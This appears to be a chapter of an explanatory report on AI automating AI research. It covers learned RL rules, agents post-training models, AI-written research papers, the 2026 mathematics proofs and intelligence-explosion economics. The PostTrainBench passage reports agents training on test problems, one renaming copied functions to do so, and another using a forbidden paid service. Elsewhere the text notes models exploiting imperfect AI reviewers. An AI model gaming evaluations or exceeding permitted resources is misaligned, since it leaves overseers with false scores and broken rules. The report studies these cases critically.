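In Self-play SWE-RL, the model made its own bugs, but people still designed the rewards and the learning rule, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. Researchers have begun to test how much of that work machines can take over. The tests range from a narrow one, in which a machine searches for a better learning rule for video games, to an open-ended one, in which an AI agent gets a research question and has to write a publishable paper.

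### A learned learning rule

GRPO, PPO and the other learning rules described so far are formulas that people worked out by hand. DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system published in Nature in 2025, learned its rule from experience. It replaces the formula with a neural network, called the meta-network, that defines the loss, the quantity that an agent's training tries to reduce (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*, the project's web page).

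The system has the two nested loops of older AutoRL work. In simplified form, they are

inner loop: θ ← θ − α ∇L_η(θ)

outer loop: η ← η + β ∇J(η)

Here θ is an agent's weights, η is the meta-network's weights, and L_η is the loss that the meta-network defines. J(η) measures how well agents perform after learning by the rule that η defines, and α and β are the step sizes. In the inner loop, agents play games and update their weights using the current rule. In the outer loop, the system changes the rule so that agents learn better.

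Suppose the rule contained a single number that set how strongly an agent reacts to a reward. If agents trained with the number at 0.10 averaged 400 points, and otherwise identical agents trained at 0.11 averaged 410, the outer loop would raise the number. The real system estimates how changing each weight of the meta-network would affect performance, and does so for all the weights at once. That takes a lot of compute, because a change in the rule affects performance only through the updates the agents make afterwards.

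The meta-network started with random weights, so the first agents learned by a random rule. Hundreds of agents could train in parallel, each in its own environment, all sharing one meta-network.

DiscoRL also had more freedom than a search over formulas would have. People decide what a conventional agent's predictions mean, such as the reward it can expect after a certain move. DiscoRL's agents make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network determines how to train and use them. The researchers later found that these predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how varied the agent's future actions would be.

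The first version, Disco57, learned its rule on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the Nature paper, gives Disco57's Atari score as 13.86, higher than the score of any earlier hand-designed rule. On the usual scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference player. The score averages only the middle half of the results, so a few extremely high ones cannot account for it.

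To test whether Disco57 worked beyond the Atari games it was discovered on, the team froze the rule and used it to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of quite different games. It did well there too. They then learned a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections and tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Disco103 did better than Disco57, and the discovered rules also worked for agents much larger than those used to find them. Oh and colleagues describe the results as state-of-the-art or competitive, depending on the benchmark.

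People still chose the games, used the game score as the reward and designed the meta-network. They also wrote the procedure that improves the meta-network, so the outer loop learns by a human-designed rule. The process doesn't feed back into itself, because an agent that excels at NetHack cannot help search for the next learning rule.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for language models. Repeating R1-Zero's RL run for a population of 200 models would cost about $40 million at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed. Developers could try to find a rule on small models and apply it to large ones. This approach worked for DiscoRL, but all the benchmarks in its published results are games.

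### Training a model to a given score

AI agents built on language models can do more kinds of research work than DiscoRL because they can write code, search the web and run experiments. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents can handle post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including fine-tuning and RL.

Each agent received a small base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. It got no starter code, training data or advice. It could use any method, but could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations.

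In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Google model that initially scored 0% on a test of writing short Python functions. The agent first trained the model on about 203,000 examples, but the training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It then supplied a file whose absence had stopped the evaluation, and the model scored 28.7%. A final training run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's use of Opus cost $4.62.

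Rank and colleagues combined the seven benchmarks into a weighted average. The weight of benchmark i is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

where the official score belongs to the finished model that the developer released. On the AIME the gap between the two is 27.5 points, and on BFCL, a test of writing exact commands for software tools, it is 83.5 points. One point on the AIME therefore counts about three times as much.

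The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official models. Much of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The base models scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives 25%, because many of their answers did not follow the required format. Showing them a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, brought the average to 18.1%. Only five of the 22 agent set-ups did better.

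Models trained by agents sometimes beat the official versions on single tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained the Google model to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The comparison is uneven because Google wanted a general assistant and the agent trained for one test, but it shows that an agent can beat an expert team on a narrow target in a few hours.

The agents used little reinforcement learning. Nearly all relied on supervised fine-tuning, and only those based on Claude tried GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, always as a second stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents were free to choose their method, but they mostly varied the data and settings of a standard recipe.

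Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a study of more structured agents for this work, gives scores for agents that use newer models, working on one of the four base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The three agents in the table use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Test (scores in %) | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
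| Commands for tools (BFCL) | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| School word problems | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| Python functions | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 58.9 |
| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 16.1 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 |
| AIME | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 30.3 |

The untrained model averaged 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap to the official model. Opus 4.6 closed 36% in the original study. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers four base models, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The agents are still erratic, and Kimi K3, which did best of the three on four tests, scored zero on tool commands.

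Scores may rise further because researchers now train agents specifically to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training tasks in bulk. Its developers record how agents carry out these tasks, then train a model on the records so that it can do post-training itself. This is a narrow form of recursive self-improvement, and it requires a score for every task.

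Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the runs, and replaced the score of any run that broke the rules with the base model's score. The auditor flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs. In one of them, the agent had copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in a run that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's paid service, then did so about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in the text available to it.

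Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, because their best agent also broke the rules most often. Their results support this only weakly, since the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations.

In a July 2026 tutorial for its own RL software, NVIDIA described a coding agent, running GPT-5.5, that built a task in which a model counts coloured stars in computer-generated images. The agent then trained a model with 2 billion weights on the task, raising its accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. The agent did a lot of work that an engineer would otherwise have done. But the program that draws the stars has the exact count, so it can supply unlimited training examples with correct answers. A person chose the task, set a five-hour limit and told the agent to use supervised fine-tuning, so the accuracy gain did not come from RL. NVIDIA recommends leaving goals and final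 decisions to researchers.

### Two unpublished papers

Agents have done well on other research tasks that come with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which agents beat human experts, for example at speeding up the training of a model the size of GPT-2. But a score cannot help an agent choose a hypothesis or decide what evidence would settle a question.

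Some developers have tested AI's ability to do open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, and reviewers have accepted a few. But conference review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

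Kirgis and colleagues therefore used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. The agents worked on both, and researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

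Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had a $3,000 budget for model usage, plus credits for renting GPUs. The agents could hand work to subagents and get feedback from three outside reviewing tools and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The team extended the original five-day deadline by a day when the first drafts fell short of the agents' own standard. It also fixed a software fault and asked for clearer writing, but gave no help with the research.

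Of the team's collaborators, 11 made a prediction about the engineering, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Instead, the agents surveyed the literature, repaired failing GPU servers and used hundreds of GPU hours on real experiments. The original authors thought the first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and the agents also produced a few minor findings that interested them.

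The papers themselves were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is a strong accept, the personas paper received a 2 and the other a 1. Both reviewers said the experiments were badly motivated and the writing was hard to follow. In the second study, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and then argued that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

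According to the logs, the personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, then used most of the remaining time to write a paper about its negative result. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

The agents' own AI reviewer had also raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one of the outside tools rated the early drafts more favorably, both agents gave its assessment too much weight.

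### Knowing when to give up

In PostTrainBench, the rise from 28.7% to 37.3% showed that the agent's change had helped. A failed experiment is harder to interpret, because the idea may be wrong or the experiment may have been too weak to show that it was right. Suppose an idea is sound, but a small, quick experiment would confirm it only 30% of the time. An agent that drops ideas after one failed experiment will discard it 70% of the time. If the agent instead runs three independent experiments and drops the idea only when all of them fail, the figure falls to 34%. The agents in the shadow evaluations tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and moved on quickly, so they may well have discarded good ones.

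The agents gave up individual ideas too early, but once they had committed to a paper, they kept revising it despite repeated bad reviews. Starting again would have meant discarding days of work based on a judgement that no program could confirm. Kirgis and colleagues note that the set-up may have encouraged this, since the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed.

RL might teach this kind of judgement if a reliable judge of research existed. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a good enough reviewer could drive fast progress. AI reviewers correctly rejected both of the agents' drafts, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A model trained against an AI reviewer could also learn to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses, as models have done with other imperfect judges.

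Cost is another obstacle. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 512 attempts in each step. If each attempt were a research project with a budget of $3,000, one step would take six days and cost about $1.5 million, plus the GPUs for the experiments. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps. Developers would need far fewer attempts or much shorter projects, but shorter projects give less practice in deciding when to abandon a long one.

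### Small samples and newer models

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak accept. If that were correct, two agents would both fail 49% of the time. Two failures in two attempts don't rule out a true success rate of 75% at the usual 5% level.

The rejections alone are therefore weak evidence. The logs are better evidence because they show the same mistakes recurring. The team repeated the study on data for tables using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own agent software, in case the first set-up had held the model back. Unlike the first agent, this one spent all $3,000 in just over two days, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It did find a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

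Wu and colleagues (2026) reported similar habits in older models in an earlier benchmark, *InnovatorBench*. Agents based on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 were impatient and managed resources poorly on research tasks that involve writing code. So these weaknesses have lasted through more than one generation of models, while scores on PostTrainBench rose steeply. GPT-5.5 still had to be prompted to continue whenever it stopped early on that benchmark.

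However, developers have released stronger models since the shadow evaluations, and the team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest available model at the time. Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Models inside the laboratories may be better researchers than those outsiders can test. Trial runs with reasoning switched off had also produced much worse papers, which suggests that better reasoning helps.

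The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclosed this, published the reviews, and surveyed collaborators with other views. In a separate post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they call the findings tentative and say they would like people who disagree to join the core team for future studies.

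The most important uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. An agent trying to improve a score could have made some of the advances described earlier. For instance, it could have found ScaleRL's gain from more precise arithmetic by trying enough settings. But DeepSeek decided to train R1-Zero without human examples before any score could show that this would work. If most progress can come from improving a score, the rising scores on PostTrainBench matter more than the two rejected papers. The laboratories' reports on their own use of AI are one of the few other sources of evidence on this question, and a later section examines them through METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

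### People and AI as joint researchers

If AI is strong at engineering and weak at research judgement, an obvious response is to keep people in charge of the judgement. Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argued for this in December 2025, before these tests, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, instead of trying to remove people from AI research as fast as possible. They also want developers to create benchmarks and training data for that skill, as developers already do for coding.

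Weston and Foerster claim that having people and AI do research together would be both faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone. It would be faster because people and AI are good at different things and AI is not yet ready to improve itself alone. Researchers found big advances, such as RL with verifiable rewards, only after many small results and dead ends, and a good AI collaborator could shorten that search. It would be safer because people could steer the work at every stage. A system that improved itself alone might pursue a badly specified goal, and Weston and Foerster criticise the "Era of Experience" for leaving people fewer chances to intervene.

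The shadow evaluations give some support to the claim about speed. The agents started from sensible hypotheses and could run the experiments, so a researcher who spent an hour a day telling them which tests were too weak might have made both projects succeed. Nobody has tried this. Weston and Foerster's paper makes an argument but reports no experiment comparing joint research with autonomous research.

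Weston and Foerster's argument that co-improvement is faster may also stop applying as AI improves. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Once an AI system has better research judgement than its human partners, waiting for them will slow it down. Safety would then be the reason to keep people involved, and a company racing its competitors would have to accept slower progress to do so.

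## The 2026 mathematics results and how far they carry over to other work

The research agents in the last section did well when a program scored their work and badly when they had to judge it themselves. Training on checkable rewards has advanced furthest in mathematics, where work can be scored exactly. In about two years, AI systems went from olympiad problems to claimed results on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

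### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaZero had exact rules and an exact result for every game. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, gets both from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. AlphaProof proposes a step, such as treating even and odd n separately. Lean rejects the step if it breaks a rule of logic. Otherwise, Lean returns what remains to be proved, which in this example is the two cases. When nothing remains, the proof is complete and AlphaProof gets its reward. AlphaProof searches through possible steps much as AlphaZero searches through moves, and trains its network on what the search finds.

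*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaProof. A language model translated ordinary problems into millions of Lean statements. Mistranslated problems were still useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For the hardest problems, it generated variants and trained on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system achieved a silver-medal score. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took days, while contestants get nine hours.

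### From olympiads to open problems

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores with language models that wrote their proofs in prose. OpenAI's model used no tools and no Lean, according to a post in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025). Its reward was therefore probably less exact than AlphaProof's. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI told Scientific American that proofs are harder to evaluate than numerical answers. Her colleague Alexander Wei described the training only in general terms, as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad.

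Scores on harder problems then rose quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but faulty questions could explain only part of the rise.

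Sets of open problems, such as Epoch AI's set of 68 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, are appealing because they have no answer key that could leak. However, a problem can count as open even though someone has already published most of a solution. In January 2026, OpenAI and the company Harmonic announced that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, but some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work, according to TechSpot.

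That objection became less convincing in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

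### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Clay's official wording allows four kinds of solution. Versions A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that it can break down, possibly with the help of an outside force.

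On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* claimed to prove C and D, two of the problem's four versions. In its proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. An OpenAI researcher estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. People steered the work by assigning the four versions to different groups of agents and passing the most useful ideas between groups. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

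The Lean check supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

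Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs m + 5 because it adds up a different series. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they think the paper needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

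Many experts also think that OpenAI solved the less interesting problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that they want to know whether a fluid can break down with no outside force, and that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. He says the model exploited a loophole in Clay's wording. That gives the model too much of the responsibility, since OpenAI deliberately set some of its agents to work on C and D.

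The proof's originality is also unsettled. Quanta Magazine traced the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced singularities using less well-behaved forces. By October, experts who had read more of the proof thought its resemblance to the earlier work might be superficial, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of Scientific American's reporting.

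### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI followed on 6 October with 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an evaluation that gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the families, or about 234 problems. That is roughly 6% of the problems attempted, though OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

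One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. An outsider has repeated the check. A paper on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions is much less secure, because it relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release.

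The table gives the position of the main claims at the end of November 2026.

| Claim | Formal check | Outside confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Complete Lean proof, which differs from the paper | Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled"; its review continues |
| 372 families of results (OpenAI, October) | Complete Lean certificates for 42% at release | Limited; most formal statements had no outside confirmation at release |
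| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics (OpenAI, October) | None published | None; OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude, November) | 17 million lines of Lean | Two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Incomplete; a necessary data file is missing | None possible yet |

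The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeta function's non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that a proof has been certified, quoting a joint statement of 21 November from Lean's developers and the group that supports its mathematical library. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published four days later, reports that nobody outside the team had confirmed the formal statement. The first account is more credible because it quotes the certifying bodies directly. The proof was joint work, since Alpöge chose the approach and Claude worked out parts of it. Nobody has yet read the whole proof, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't fully understand Claude's parts.

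### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

OpenAI has disclosed very little about the training. It began training the model on 28 August, switched the Navier–Stokes agents to a further-trained version partway through, and reported that performance was still improving. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but doesn't describe the training method. TechSpot links the results to training on pass-or-fail tasks, which is plausible given how OpenAI trained o1, but OpenAI hasn't said this itself.

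Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much pretraining, RL and inference compute each contributed to the success. Even OpenAI doesn't know how much the 10,000 agents helped. According to IT之家, its researcher Noam Brown guesses that the agents' collaboration accounted for less than 10% of the success, and he gives more weight to the underlying model and its ability to work for a long time.

The results also leave the pass@k dispute open. The proofs show that large models can find arguments no human had found, but outsiders cannot compare the model with its base model because OpenAI has released neither. AlphaProof is better evidence for RL itself because DeepMind published its method, though the problems it solved were much easier.

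### Ord on asking the right questions

Before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of mathematics. He writes that computers have already taken over numerical calculation and much of algebra, and that mathematicians moved on to other work. In his view, if AI takes over proof, people would still have to choose the questions and invent new fields.

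Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that worked through them in order, proving each true one in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Good mathematicians somehow think of important questions without first generating all the unimportant ones. Ord sees very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this. There is no good benchmark for it, and so no good reward to train on.

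Rewarding a model for creating a new field is even harder. Probability theory gave people concepts, such as expected value, that they needed to state many questions, but its worth became clear only as others used it. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed this delay on the Dwarkesh Podcast. According to the programme notes, verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take up to a century.

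All the results in the table answer questions that people had already asked, so they don't refute Ord. But he doesn't claim a permanent limit, and he thinks AI may learn the other skills quickly.

### Patel's reply

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts most of Ord's description of today's systems but draws a different conclusion for AI. He points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without needing to ask deep questions. Mathematicians value a conjecture mainly for the understanding that a proof may bring, while AI laboratories want training methods that measurably work, whether or not anyone understands why. Working through thousands of ideas would therefore be worth far more to the laboratories than to mathematicians.

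Patel gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Others had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, was useful. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields might have been enough, and AI has shown both strengths in mathematics.

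The zeta result fits this description, since its paper presents the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The transformer is a less convincing example because it is chosen with hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had many other promising combinations to test and no way of knowing which would matter.

### A proof check is cheaper than an experiment

Patel's analogy is weakest on the cost and accuracy of feedback. Checking a proof in Lean gives the same result every time, whereas a training experiment can make a useless idea look good by chance. Suppose agents test 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 10 really help. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a helpful change and a 5% chance of making a useless one look helpful. The agents will approve about 8 helpful changes and 50 useless ones. Testing those 58 again leaves about 6 helpful changes and 2 or 3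 useless ones.

Noise is therefore manageable if experiments are cheap enough to repeat. But an RL run of 10,000 GPU-hours costs $20,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, so testing 4,000 ideas with runs of that size would cost $80 million. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's mathematics results cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost $400,000 to $4 million in total.

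Smaller experiments would save money but can favour the wrong method, as short runs would have done in the ScaleRL study. There is no equivalent problem in Lean, where a short correct proof is as valid as a long one.

Patel has a reasonable answer to part of this. A laboratory needs only a few successes, and a method that makes training more efficient also makes later experiments cheaper. Some measurements, such as how well a model predicts new text, are also less noisy than benchmark scores. But the more expensive experiments are, the more it matters which ideas the agents choose to test. Choosing well is close to the skill that Ord finds missing, and the agents that attempted open AI research in the last section were poor at it.

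### Does the skill transfer?

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from smaller models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. Training with RL also improved its performance in other areas, while supervised fine-tuning often made it lose general skills.

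This is encouraging for the direct route, but most of the other tasks, such as science questions and coding, also have checkable answers. The gains seem to carry over less well to work without checkable answers, as R1-Zero's poor writing and conversation suggested. Nobody has published a comparable test of the 2026 mathematics models on that kind of work.

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests whether a model can cope with unfamiliar tasks. It puts the model in small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC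 Prize Foundation, 2026).

The lower score is the one to compare with other models. The higher score shows that much of the remaining difficulty lay in how the model kept track of its work. Either score is strong evidence against the idea that these systems can only repeat familiar solutions, though developers may have trained on similar games after March. But the environments have definite goals, so a high score is little evidence of research judgement or of ability in other work that no program can score. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

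### LeCun and Karpathy

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still regards large language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that text contains too little of what children learn by seeing and handling things, and that an intelligent system must plan using an internal model of the world. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, only about 0.005% of 10,000-token answers will avoid such an error.

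The calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Reasoning-trained models correct some of theirs, and the long proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the calculation. LeCun's point about the physical world is much stronger, because success in mathematics is barely evidence against it. It is a serious problem for the direct route. The indirect route could begin without physical skills, since AI research happens mostly on computers, but its later systems would still have to acquire them.

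Before the 2026 results, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that AGI was about a decade away. One of his objections, like Ord's, was that models learn very little from each attempt in RL. Developers can compensate for this inefficiency with more compute for as long as they can afford it.

Karpathy also objected that models don't keep learning from experience as people do. The usual reply is that a model can keep notes and reread them, and Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that managing such information well can help a great deal. But notes have to fit into what the model can read at once, and they leave its weights unchanged. It isn't yet known whether they can replace the judgement a researcher builds up over years. Patel has nevertheless moved away from Karpathy's estimate. Earlier in 2026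 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030.

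## Economic models of an intelligence explosion

Patel's argument about the laboratories relies on a feedback loop in which better training methods make experiments cheaper, and cheaper experiments lead to more methods. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made a stronger claim: an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economists have since expressed this as a condition on a few numbers.

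### The condition on r

Suppose AI systems already do all AI research and the number of chips is fixed. Software quality here means training efficiency, so doubling it halves the compute needed to train a model of the same ability. Assume that research speed is proportional to software quality, because the same chips can do more research with better software. Let r be the number of times quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

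Cumulative research must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for quality to double once, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the research also goes twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

| r | Factor | 2nd doubling (months) | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
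| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 58 months. Nothing real improves infinitely, so the formula must fail before then. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives another reason that it fails. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time for one trip around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. In the example, the 21st doubling would take less than four days, while a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but probably not to zero. Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, a possibility he thinks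 others have neglected.

So r > 1 means that progress speeds up, which is already a lot. It doesn't mean that progress becomes unlimited.

### Estimating r

In practice, researchers estimate r from history, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency triples every year while effort also triples, then

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by nine economists, uses these values and puts AI exactly on the borderline. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining. The study also cites estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold growth a year for the whole training process. With the same growth in effort, these would give r = 1.1 and r = 2.1.

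Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the historical method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are uncertain enough that r could be below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect.

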